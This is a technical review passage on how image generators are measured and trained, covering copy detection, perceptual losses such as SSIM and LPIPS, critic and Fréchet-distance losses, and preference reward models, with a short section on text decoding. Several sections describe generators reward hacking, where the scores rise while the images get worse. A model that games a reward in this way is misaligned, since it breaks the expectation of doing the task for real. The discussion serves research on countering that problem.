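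One method for finding exact copies divides the pixel distance from each generated image to the nearest training image by the typical distance between that training image and its own nearest neighbours. Without this division, plain images would look like copies because they are close to many others. The method needs manual tuning for each collection and, like other pixel comparisons, can miss slightly shifted copies.

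Automatic scores for copying were less reliable. Stein and colleagues tested two of them by replacing the training images with test images the models had never seen and so could not have copied. The scores hardly changed, so they were mostly measuring something other than copying.

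## Training on perceptual distances, critics and feature statistics

Engineers who want better-looking images can train on a measure that predicts human judgement better than pixel error or likelihood does. The measure must be differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how a small change to any pixel would alter the score. SSIM, LPIPS, a network that recognises fakes and even FID are all differentiable. But a measure that ranks existing images as people do can still work badly as a loss, because training pushes the model towards any output that scores well, including kinds of image on which nobody has tested the measure.

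### SSIM, LPIPS and a model of visible error

Snell, Ridgeway and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Generate Images With Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their loss. Two of them compressed greyscale photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into 256 numbers and reconstructed them. One minimised squared error and the other maximised SSIM. Twenty people each compared the reconstructions of 100 photographs with the originals. They preferred the SSIM version for 86.25% of the photographs, and every participant chose it at least 63% of the time.

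For photographs of 96 by 96 pixels, the researchers trained a network on MS-SSIM, which repeats the comparison at five scales, halving the size of the image each time. Participants ranked its reconstructions against those of networks trained on squared error and on mean absolute error, which averages the differences without squaring them. The MS-SSIM network's reconstructions came first in 709 of 1,000 rankings.

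SSIM rewards contrast that squared error discourages. Suppose the detail a decoder produces in a small window has a correlation of 0.5 with the real detail. Squared error is lowest when the decoded detail has half the real contrast, which looks blurred. SSIM, ignoring its small constants, is highest at full contrast, where squared error is a third higher than its minimum.

LPIPS predicts human choices better than SSIM, but it is not always a better loss. *A Loss Function for Generative Neural Networks Based on Watson's Perceptual Model* (Czolbe, Krause and colleagues, 2020) compared the two with the Watson model, an older model of visible error from image compression. The Watson model splits an image into small blocks, measures the strength of coarse and fine patterns in each block, and weights differences by how visible they are. The researchers adapted it and fitted its settings to the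 votes in BAPPS, but it matched fewer of those votes than LPIPS did.

They then used each measure to train variational autoencoders, which can generate new images from random codes. Faces from the model trained with LPIPS had convincing strands of hair and skin flaws, but also strong grid-like patterns. Faces from the model trained with the Watson measure were smoother and had few such artifacts. On handwritten digits, the version of LPIPS that agreed best with human votes produced shapes that nobody could recognise as digits.

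Czolbe and colleagues judged these images themselves, without independent raters. They suggest that classifiers become insensitive to noise and blur during training, so a decoder trained on a classifier's features can produce such flaws with little increase in its loss.

The choice of classifier matters too. Pihlgren, Nikolaidou and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks*, tested 14 classifiers on four tasks, taking features from four depths in each. The depth of the features mattered at least as much as the choice of network. The best networks were VGG networks, an old design, without the batch normalisation added in later versions. More accurate classifiers were not more useful, which fits what Kumar and colleagues found for similarity judgements.

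### Eleven metrics tested as losses

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, asked people to compare the results of training on 11 metrics. They first screened 17 metrics by adjusting an image to reduce its distance from an original under each metric, as in their work on DISTS. Even when they started from a compressed photograph instead of noise, many of the final images looked worse than that photograph.

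For each of the 11 metrics they kept, the researchers trained four networks, one each for removing noise, removing blur, enlarging photographs and compressing them. Each network was trained first on mean absolute error and then on its own metric. Twenty-five people compared 4,400 pairs of results, with the original shown between the two images. At least five people judged each pair.

People preferred the networks trained on LPIPS and DISTS for every task except noise removal. Mean absolute error and MS-SSIM did best on that task because the LPIPS and DISTS networks sometimes kept noise as if it were texture. The researchers had designed DISTS themselves, but LPIPS, which came from another group, did about as well on all tasks except enlargement.

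Many of the other metrics produced worse pictures than mean absolute error, even though they were meant to match human perception more closely. MS-SSIM was not significantly better than mean absolute error on any of the four tasks, in contrast to Snell and colleagues' result. The earlier study used small greyscale images under heavy compression, where preserving contrast may matter more.

The artifacts differed by metric. FSIM, VSI and GMSD, which rely heavily on brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, produced ripples around edges. MAD produced white dots, and VIF exaggerated contrast. MS-SSIM and absolute error left blur.

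The table compares how well some of the metrics predicted human judgement on the TID2013 photographs and on the outputs of these networks. The first column gives the rank correlation with quality ratings. The other columns give the percentage of votes each metric matched, where guessing would match 50%.

| Metric | TID2013 | Noise removal | Blur removal | Enlargement | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
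| VSI | 0.90 | 51.8 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 57.6 |
| GMSD | 0.83 | 41.7 | 45.4 | 46.9 | 56.7 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.80 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
| DISTS | 0.83 | 60.2 | 79.0 | 70.4 | 83.3 |
| LPIPS | 0.67 | 65.7 | 78.8 | 76.8 | 83.4 |

VSI had the highest correlation on TID2013 of the ten metrics for which Ding and colleagues report one, but it performed close to chance on the new images. The new test is harder because it includes images from networks trained to score well on the metric. In 43 of 44 cases, the network trained on a metric also had the best average score on that metric, regardless of how people judged the results.

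Changing an image before compression can also raise the compressed version's score on a quality metric. *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality* describes a 2022 study of image-quality metrics that altered images for this purpose.

 When 531 people compared the results in pairs, they preferred the images without this preprocessing, even though the altered ones had better scores.

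### Perceptual losses in diffusion models

Many image generators already use a perceptual loss, but not to train the part that learns to denoise. In latent diffusion, a compressor turns each image into a smaller code, a diffusion model learns to generate codes, and a decoder turns the codes back into pixels. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* that engineers train the compressor with the perceptual loss LPIPS and a critic, a network trained to recognise reconstructed images. The denoising loss is therefore a poor measure of how well the system renders fine detail, which depends largely on the decoder.

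Models that denoise pixels directly have no separate decoder, and recent versions add the perceptual loss to the diffusion training itself. PixelGen, a model from early 2026, adds LPIPS and a distance between DINOv2 features to its pixel loss. *A Language-Informed Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) follows the same method, giving LPIPS a weight of 0.1 and the DINOv2 distance 0.01. It turns both off when the input is mostly noise. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) uses a similar cut-off for a one-step image generator, because predictions from very noisy inputs are too blurry to compare usefully with a sharp photograph.

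A perceptual term also has a theoretical drawback. Ordinary diffusion sampling relies on the network predicting the average of all the clean images that fit the noisy one, which is the prediction that minimizes squared error. A different prediction minimizes a perceptual distance, so the samples may drift away from the distribution of the training images.

Lin and colleagues found signs of such a drift when they continued training a pixel diffusion model called DeCo with PixelGen's perceptual losses. The images gained fine detail and scored higher on automatic tests of single-image quality. But FID worsened slightly, from 33.3 to 34.1, and the losses made colours duller and contrast weaker. *DiffusionBench* (2026) trained PixelGen and two other pixel models with a common recipe and found that they typically had a higher FID than latent models after 80 passes through the training data. Neither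 comparison shows which images people would prefer.

### Training against a critic

GANs replace the fixed measure with a critic that learns during training. The critic D gives each image a number, which should be high for real images and low for generated ones. Lin and colleagues use a common version of the two losses:

critic loss = ½·E[max(0, 1 − D(real))] + ½·E[max(0, 1 + D(generated))]

generator loss = −E[D(generated)]

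Here E is the average over images. The program alternates between improving the critic and improving the generator.

A perfect critic would output +1 for images that are more common among real ones and −1 for images that are more common among generated ones. Substituting these values into the formula gives a loss of 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance. Such a critic would do as well as the ideal observer in a real-or-fake test. Actual critics are networks of limited size, so they miss some differences and can misclassify generated images as real.

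A critic discourages blur because it judges an image without comparing it to one particular original. When a sharp edge could be in any of ten positions, a smear across all ten minimises the expected squared error. Real photographs contain few such smears, so the critic learns to reject them, and the generator scores better with a sharp edge in one position. Ledig and colleagues found higher opinion scores after adding a critic to squared error, which fits this explanation.

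The same mechanism can reduce variety. The generator's loss is an average over its own outputs, so it doesn't directly penalize the generator for kinds of image it never makes. Suppose the generator always draws the edge in the third position. A good critic would learn that this position is too common and reject it. The generator might then move every edge to the fourth position until the critic adapts again. This cycle can continue without the generator ever covering all ten positions. Likelihood training has the opposite bias, because it heavily penalizes a model for missing kinds of image that appear in the training data.

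A low generator loss is also hard to interpret, since it may only mean that the critic is weak. Ding and colleagues tested whether a critic's output could serve as a quality score for single images. On a standard collection of distorted photographs, the output's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.366, compared with 0.95 for DISTS. They suggest that the critic's average output over many images may still be informative.

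Lin and colleagues limited the drop in variety by adding a critic only after ordinary diffusion training and keeping the original loss function. Their critic used DINOv2 features, and they applied it only at noise levels where the picture's layout was already fairly settled. Compared with the same amount of further training without a critic, this improved DeCo's FID from 33.27 to 28.59. Recall, a measure of variety, rose from 0.361 to 0.406.

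The critic mainly restored fine detail. In photographs, patterns weaken at a fairly steady rate as they get finer, and a single exponent describes that rate. The exponent was about 2.19 for the real photographs and 2.59 for DeCo, whose fine detail was too weak. The critic lowered DeCo's to 2.24. An ordinary sharpening filter, tuned to add a similar amount of fine detail, improved FID only to 32.3, so the critic did more than sharpen the images.

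A weakness of these results is that they come from automatic scores. On TOPIQ, which rates images without comparing them to an original, DeCo scored 0.711 before the critic and 0.768 after it, but real photographs scored only 0.57, so a higher TOPIQ score does not necessarily mean a more realistic picture.

The method did not produce the same overall improvement in two latent diffusion models. Lin and colleagues think the fixed decoder is a major reason. In one of the models, the decoder weakened changes to fine detail by a factor of 3.5 to 11, so the critic had little influence over the detail people would see.

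### Using Fréchet distance as a loss

A critic can be unstable because it changes throughout training. FID is fixed and compares whole collections of images, but a reliable estimate requires tens of thousands of them, far more than one training step can use. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) introduces FD-loss to overcome this limit.

At each step, the generator makes about 1,000 images. The program calculates their features and adds them to a store of features from recent steps, which might cover 50,000 images. It computes the means and covariances over the whole store, but adjusts the generator only through the newest images. Suppose the average of one feature is 5.2 across the store and 5.0 for real photographs. The loss then pushes the new images towards lower values of that feature, while the older values stay fixed.

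Another version keeps running averages instead of a store. The researchers weighted each new batch at 0.1% and the previous averages at 99.9%. Both versions need only the means and covariances of the real photographs, so the generator receives no real images during this stage.

The researchers started from trained generators and continued training them with FD-loss. The table shows results for a small one-step generator, pMF-B, trained on Inception features.

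| Images used to estimate the statistics | FID after training |
|---|---|
| No further training | 3.31 |
| Newest batch only (1,024) | 3.84 |
| Store of 5,000 | 1.05 |
| Store of 50,000 | 0.89 |
| Store of 500,000 | 1.22 |
| Running averages | 0.81 |

Estimates from only the newest batch were too noisy, and the generator got worse. A very large store also worked less well, because many of its features came from images the generator would no longer make.

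FD-loss can also turn a multi-step model into a one-step model. The diffusion model JiT-L usually runs its network 200 times per image and has an FID of 2.59. When it generated images in one step, its FID was 292 before training with FD-loss and 0.77 afterward.

The covariances in the loss discourage images that are too similar to each other. The largest pMF generator's recall rose from 0.59 to 0.68 after training with a mixture of three feature spaces, while its precision fell slightly, from 0.80 to 0.77.

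### Scoring better than real photographs

The best generators in the study reached an FID of 0.72, below the 1.68 of real photographs kept out of the training set, but people can still tell the generated images from real ones.

Yang and colleagues therefore introduced FDr6, which combines six feature spaces. For each one, they divide the Fréchet distance of the generated images by that of the held-out real photographs:

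ratio = FD(generated, training) / FD(held-out real, training)

FDr6 is the average of the six ratios. Real photographs score 1, and higher values are worse. The feature spaces come from Inception-v3, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. These networks learned in different ways, such as by naming objects, filling in missing parts of images or matching images with captions.

The next table shows results for pMF-B trained on different feature spaces. None of these versions trained on CLIP features, so the CLIP ratio is an independent check.

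| Features used for training | FID | CLIP ratio | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Held-out real photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on SigLIP2 features more than doubled the FID but halved the CLIP ratio. Yang and colleagues thought that the version with the lowest FID did not look the best, and that versions trained on newer features produced objects with better structure. This is their own judgment from sample images, not the result of a rating experiment.

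FDr6 depends heavily on the feature spaces with the largest ratios. Before the extra training, SigLIP2 and CLIP accounted for about two-thirds of pMF-B's total. The researchers describe FDr6 as a more robust automatic metric than FID, not as a replacement for human judgement.

In a human study of the models trained on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE together, seventeen people cast 2,929 valid votes. In each trial, they saw two unlabelled grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity, or called it a tie. People preferred the newly trained generators to the original versions in all three families of models.

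The largest pMF generator did best in the comparisons with real photographs, but people still preferred the photographs. Its FID of 0.77 would rank it ahead of the photographs, while its FDr6 of 1.89 ranks it behind them, in agreement with people's preference. The study did not compare these models with versions trained on Inception features alone, so it does not show directly how many more votes they received because of training on the mixture.

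### When the score improves and the pictures do not

FID lost its value as a guide partly because generators became very good, and partly because training on a score pushes the generator to exploit whatever the score misses. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. To show this, Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on Inception-based scores with steps 100 times larger than usual. The model reached an Inception score of 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and an FID of 2.09. However, its pictures had unnatural colours and obvious flaws, and FDr6 rose to 50.66.

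Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, left a generator unchanged and searched for one noise pattern that would lower FID when added to all its images. The noise was clearly visible, but FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56.

The problem also arose during ordinary training on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000 of one run, the training loss improved steadily and the Inception ratio fell by 29.4%, but the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%.

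Using several feature spaces makes this harder, because one network may detect a flaw that another misses. Training the large JiT-H model on a mixture of three feature spaces instead of Inception alone reduced its FDr6 from 10.18 to 2.65, while its FID rose slightly, from 0.72 to 0.75. But a fixed mixture still has gaps, and Yang and colleagues believe that none of the networks they tested detects every remaining flaw.

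Gao and colleagues' remedy, AdvFD, adds a feature network trained alongside the generator. Training alternates between updating this network to increase the Fréchet distance between real and generated images and updating the generator to reduce it. The network acts like a critic that scores sets of images instead of single images.

Without a safeguard, the network could increase the distance just by making all its features larger. Doubling every value would quadruple the distance without revealing any new flaw. AdvFD prevents this by rescaling the features so that those of real images always have about the same spread in every direction. Compared with FD-loss, AdvFD lowered FDr6 and a similar average over three feature spaces by 32 to 41% for two sizes of JiT. The published examples also have fewer visible artifacts.

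Feature losses can also train the compressor instead of the generator. Compressors that turn images into tokens usually learn by reconstructing pixels. *FeaTok* trains its compressor only to reconstruct the features of a pretrained network. A separate decoder learns to turn the tokens into pixels, but its pixel loss cannot change the tokens. With three of the four pretrained networks tested, training the compressor on features gave a lower FID than training it on pixels, and combining both losses gave results in between.

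With guidance, the best version had an FDr6 of 3.08, compared with 4.11 for BAR-L, the best earlier token-based model. FID would have ranked BAR-L ahead, because its ratio on Inception features alone was 0.61, compared with 1.09 for the best version.

A model built on pretrained features might have an unfair advantage on a test that uses similar features, but this overlap alone does not explain the result. Without guidance, the large version trained on DINOv3 features had a better SigLIP2 ratio (5.57) than the one trained on SigLIP2 features (6.29). *FeaTok* also reports that three networks that predict human preferences gave it higher scores than earlier models, although it was not trained on those scores.

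## Training image models on human preferences

Preference training pushes a generator towards the images that people choose, whereas critics and Fréchet losses push it towards a collection of real photographs. A person sees two images made from the same prompt and picks the better one. Researchers fit a network, called a reward model, to many such choices, then adjust the generator so that its images score higher. Developers tune text and music models in much the same way.

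### From choices to scores

A reward model gives a score r to an image for a particular prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952, converts the scores of two images into the chance that a person prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

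*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that training minimises the average of −log P, where P is the probability the network gives to the choice a person made. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 nats when the person picks A and 1.31 nats when they pick B. Many image models are also trained with a negative log-likelihood, but here it measures how well the network predicts people's votes rather than images.

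### Who judged, and how well reward models predict them

Three datasets from 2023 started most of this work. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used annotators hired through a data-labelling company. They graded each image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, and then ranked the images for each prompt. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) used a web app where people wrote their own prompts and chose between the resulting images. The first Human Preference Score (HPS) used about 25,000 choices by members of an online image-making community, and its successor, HPSv2, used paid annotators.

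*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) added images from newer generators and about 58,000 real photographs. Its annotators first had to agree with a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs.

| Reward model | Comparisons in its dataset | Who judged | Accuracy on held-out choices | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 137,000 | Trained annotators | 65.1% | 65.3% |
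| PickScore (Pick-a-Pic) | 584,000 | 4,375 app users | 70.5% | 68.0% |
| HPSv2 | 798,000 | 10 annotators per image | 83.3% | 59.9% |
| HPSv3 | 1.17 million | 9 to 19 annotators per pair | 76.9% | 76.5% |

The rows are not directly comparable. Kirstain and colleagues gave half a point when only one side called a tie, so random answers would score 56.8%. Their human figure measures how well friends and colleagues guessed the prompt writer's choice without knowing what the writer had in mind. HPSv2's accuracy is far above the agreement figure for its data, probably because the combined verdict of several annotators is easier to predict than one person's vote.

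Accuracy also falls when a preference model is tested on another group's dataset. HPSv3 matched 66.8% of human choices on the ImageReward test set, and ImageReward matched 58.6% on the HPSv3 test set, which contains images from much newer generators.

Newer reward models use larger networks and more votes. *PosterReward* (2026) describes models that process both images in a pair together, an approach it traces to UnifiedReward. It also describes a version for image editing called OneReward. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million votes covering more than 100 generators. The votes came from Arena, a public site where visitors compare the outputs of unnamed models.

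Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev, an open image generator, using reward models trained on different numbers of votes. An AI judge preferred the tuned generator to the original more often when the reward model was trained on more votes: in 53.7% of comparisons with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with all the votes.

### Tuning the generator

The simplest way to use a reward model is to choose among a generator's images without changing the generator. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images for each prompt, partly by adding phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompt, and kept the one with the highest PickScore. People preferred it to a single ordinary image 71.4% of the time.

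Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The program generates images, scores them and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Su and colleagues give the usual goal, which is to maximise

average reward − β · KL(tuned‖original)

The second term penalises the tuned model for moving away from the original. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each image by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one image scores one point higher than another, this multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

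In a simple case, this change would barely affect a likelihood loss. Suppose the original model matches real images exactly, and the scores for one prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With β = 1, tuning raises the average score by 1, and people would prefer a random tuned image to a random original one about 68% of the time. The loss on real images would rise by only 0.5 nats per image, or 0.0002 bits per dimension for a 32 by 32 colour image. With β = 0.25, people would prefer the tuned image 96% of the time and an ideal observer could identify tuned images with 98% accuracy, but the loss would rise by 0.004 bits per dimension.

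Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. Rearranging the solution above gives the reward as β·log(tuned probability / original probability), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula because both images have the same prompt. Training can therefore fit the generator's probabilities directly to the votes.

Diffusion models cannot easily calculate those probabilities, so the diffusion version of DPO uses denoising errors in their place. In the form given by Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, the loss is

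−log S(βT · (improvement on preferred image − improvement on rejected image))

Here S(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and T is the number of noise levels. The improvement is the original model's squared error minus the tuned model's squared error on the same noisy image.

This loss can fall while the model gets worse at denoising both images. Suppose the original model's error is 0.10 on each. If the tuned model's error is 0.12 on the preferred image and 0.20 on the rejected one, the improvements are −0.02 and −0.10. The first is higher by 0.08, so the loss falls. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) shows a training run in which images became oversaturated or distorted, and notes that the error on preferred images can keep rising as the difference in improvement grows. Denoising error is a proxy for negative log-likelihood, so tuning can make even the images people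 preferred less probable. The paper's safeguard against this improved the scores from several reward models.

### Human votes on tuned models

Xu and colleagues used ImageReward to compare several ways of tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their method, ReFL, runs most of the denoising steps, stops at a random point among the last ten of 40, and adjusts the network to raise the ImageReward score of the clean image it predicts there. It stops this late because earlier scores do not reliably separate good images from bad ones. ReFL also keeps training on the ordinary denoising loss to limit overfitting.

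People ranked images generated from 466 prompts written by real users. They preferred ReFL's images to the original model's 58.8% of the time. RAFT, which repeatedly trains the generator on its own highest-scoring images, did worse with each round. People preferred its images to the original model's 49.9% of the time after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. Both methods used the same reward model, so the difference came from how they used it.

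Ban and colleagues put their final version of FLUX.2-dev on Arena, where it scored 1,202 and the original scored 1,133. About 174 points on Arena's scale equal one unit of reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the 69-point lead predicts that people prefer the tuned model about 60% of the time. The margins of error, 13 and 14 points, are much smaller than the lead.

Ban and colleagues measured this progress with votes and AI judges instead of FID. Earlier comparisons suggest that FID would have been a poor guide. Xu and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.09 between FID and human preference across six generators.

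### Preferred images are not always more lifelike

Kirstain and colleagues found an even sharper conflict between FID and human preference. They generated images for 100 captions of everyday photographs, using three models at three guidance scales each, and asked people to rank the nine images for each caption. The correlation between the human and FID results was −0.900, so the models people liked best tended to have the worst FID. PickScore had a correlation of 0.917 with the human results.

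Kirstain and colleagues suspect that strong guidance caused the conflict, because it makes pictures more vivid and less like the reference photographs. Guidance had an unusually large influence on the ranking because there were only three underlying models. But the result fits the task, since someone choosing a picture for a poster has no reason to prefer one that could pass for a snapshot. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) notes that preference studies give people unlimited time with images they know to be AI-generated, and do not ask which ones are real.

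A reward model can learn this taste so thoroughly that it gives real photographs lower scores than generated images. *Position* (2025) compared photographs that had deliberate motion blur or grain with clean generated images. HPSv3 scored the clean images 5.90 points higher on average. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, that gap would mean a 99.7% probability that the clean image is preferred, but HPSv3 accounts for uncertainty in its scores, so its predicted probability would be lower. The real photographs in its training data were mostly chosen for their beauty.

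Chen and colleagues used DPO to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 851,000 preference pairs from Pick-a-Pic. The HPSv3 score rose from 10.03 to 10.79, but DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, fell from 4.09 to 3.96. In an older version of Stable Diffusion, preference methods often made images smoother or reduced their texture without a balanced gain in realism.

As a remedy, the researchers used 512 professional photographs as the preferred images. They made the rejected images by having an old image model redraw the most eye-catching part of each photograph, which usually introduced flaws. They first trained the generator to produce images closer to the photographs, then ran DPO on these pairs. Its DeQA score rose to 4.26 and its HPSv3 score to 12.77, and 18 participants preferred its images to those from the comparison models.

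These photographs were more colourful than average and had high aesthetic scores, so the method pulls the generator towards professional photography more than towards ordinary pictures. When Chen and colleagues applied the same procedure to the older model using popular AI-generated images instead of photographs, all six automatic scores were higher. A high score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that a model has become more realistic.

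Generated faces may show a similar drift. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) found that automatic measures rated faces from 24 of 27 image systems as more attractive than photographs of real people. Preference tuning could contribute, but comparing finished systems cannot separate its effect from that of the choice of training images. Faces from three recent commercial systems were rated about as attractive as the photographs or less attractive, so the drift is avoidable.

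### When the score rises and the pictures get worse

Preference tuning can also produce images that people like less. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in reward while people judge the images to be worse. Suppose people like slightly stronger colours than a camera records but dislike garish ones, and the voters saw few garish images. A reward model could learn that stronger colours are always better. The generator would then keep strengthening them well past the point where people would object.

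In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tuned the generator Janus-Pro on HPS. The HPS score and an aesthetic score rose, but colours became oversaturated and objects matched the prompts less well. After about 1,200 training steps, the scores began to collapse too. Tuning on other rewards also produced duplicated limbs and warped objects.

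The researchers then collected 202 pairs of images, each with one visibly flawed image and one flawless one. HPS scored the flawless image higher in only 53% of pairs, and ImageReward did so in 66%. Tuning a generator on HPS therefore provides little training signal against such flaws.

*GDRO* (2026) compared three tuning methods, with the reward based on how accurately a text-reading program could read the words in an image. The program gave the methods different scores, but human voters mostly called their text accuracy a tie. One method had reached high scores by making the words so large that they crowded out the rest of the picture.

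Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev on their Arena reward model alone and tracked the results throughout training. The reward kept rising, but the tuned model never won more than 50.7% of comparisons against the original. With PickScore as the reward model, it always won less than half. Images increasingly left out things that the prompt asked for. Gemini 3.5 Flash, not people, judged these comparisons. A second AI judge, GPT-5.4, gave the best versions win rates of 41.7% and 51.7%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

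Reward models often miss such omissions because they are bad at checking images against prompts. Su and colleagues gave them an image and asked them to choose between two descriptions, for example one that put an object above another and one that put it below. On one test of this kind, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 all chose correctly 50 to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. HPSv3 scored 85.9%, but the general vision-language model it was built from reportedly scored 97.0%. Training on preferences apparently weakened the model's ability to interpret a scene.

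### Counter-measures

The easiest defence against reward hacking is to stop training early, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* points out that this does not remove the causes. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that hacking was delayed, but not prevented, by continued training on the ordinary loss or by a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the original. Late in one of its runs, the generator added unrequested people and drifted towards an animated style.

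Other researchers try to fix the reward itself. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) replaces absolute scores with the share of comparisons that an image wins against others for the same prompt, so that small score differences matter less. Su and colleagues add training pairs that show the same image with a correct and an incorrect prompt, so the image's attractiveness cannot decide which one wins. Generators tuned on the resulting reward model scored an average of 5.5% higher on GenEval, a test of prompt matching, than those tuned on other reward models.

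Hong and colleagues added a second reward, ArtifactReward. They used about 200 labelled images to refine the instructions for a vision-language model that checks images for unrealistic flaws. The model picked the flawless image in 80% of their test pairs. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised Janus-Pro's realism score on a standard benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

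Ban and colleagues combined several defences, and the table shows how often Gemini preferred each version to the original FLUX.2-dev.

| Reward used for tuning | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Prompt checklist only | 36.6% |
| Arena preferences only | 50.7% |
| Preferences and checklist | 58.9% |
| Also penalising unrequested additions, for strict prompts | 64.2% |
| Averaged with a version trained with hack detectors | 66.0% |

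A vision-language model answers the checklist's roughly 18 yes-or-no questions for each prompt, such as whether a requested object is present. Used alone, the checklist produced plain images with little detail. The detectors look for garbled text and for photographic realism in pictures that should look drawn, two faults that the researchers had found in earlier versions. This unwanted realism is the opposite of the drift towards animation in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, so the direction of the error depends on the reward model and the generator.

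The win rate also depended on how the detectors entered the reward. Ban and colleagues measured 63.5% when a detected fault cancelled any positive preference reward, but only 52.6% when they gave points for passing the detectors, which gives the generator another score to exploit.

The same approach helped less on Ideogram-4, which was already the best open model on Arena. Tuning could damage its ability to render text, so every version was also trained with a reward for accurate text. With preferences as the only other reward, the tuned model won 26.6% of comparisons against the original. Adding the checklist and the penalty for additions raised this to 55.3%. In human votes on Arena, that version scored about 20 points higher than the original, so people would be expected to prefer it in about 53% of comparisons.

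## The same question for text, speech and music

Language models also train on negative log-likelihood. They generate text one token at a time, each token being a word or part of a word, and researchers usually report their loss as perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token in nats)

A model that gives every token of a real text a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options each time. On human-written text, lower perplexity means lower loss. Researchers also calculate the perplexity of model-generated text, where lower perplexity is often a bad sign.

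### Why the likeliest text is dull

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used OpenAI's GPT-2 Large to continue the openings of web pages. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several rules for choosing the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several promising versions of the text and looks for the most probable one overall. Pure sampling draws each token at random from the model's probabilities.

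The other rules also draw at random, but only after discarding unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose the next word is "door" with probability 0.60, "window" with 0.30, "gate" with 0.06 and something else with 0.04. With p = 0.95, nucleus sampling keeps the first three and rescales their probabilities to 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.0625.

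| Source of the text | Perplexity under GPT-2 Large | Passages ending in a repeated phrase |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-k sampling, 40 tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Top-k sampling, 640 tokens | 13.82 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Greedy decoding and beam search produced text far more probable than human writing, and much of it was repetitive. One continuation repeated the name of a Mexican university until it reached the length limit. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next more probable, so a model that always selects likely tokens cannot easily stop repeating it. They saw this with nearly every phrase they tried, including random ones.

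Even a perfect language model would have this problem to some extent, because the most likely output can be unlike a typical one. If a coin is slightly biased towards heads, for example, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but that almost never happens. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that language adds to the problem because people avoid saying what their listener already knows, and so have little reason to write text in which every word is easy to guess.

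Pure sampling instead produces text that is less predictable than human text. Samples from GPT-2 had almost twice the perplexity of human text, but would have had about the same perplexity if the model had learned the distribution of human text exactly. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the difference to the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, which together get too much probability. Once the model has drawn one of them, it has to continue from text unlike its training data, as Huszár described for images.

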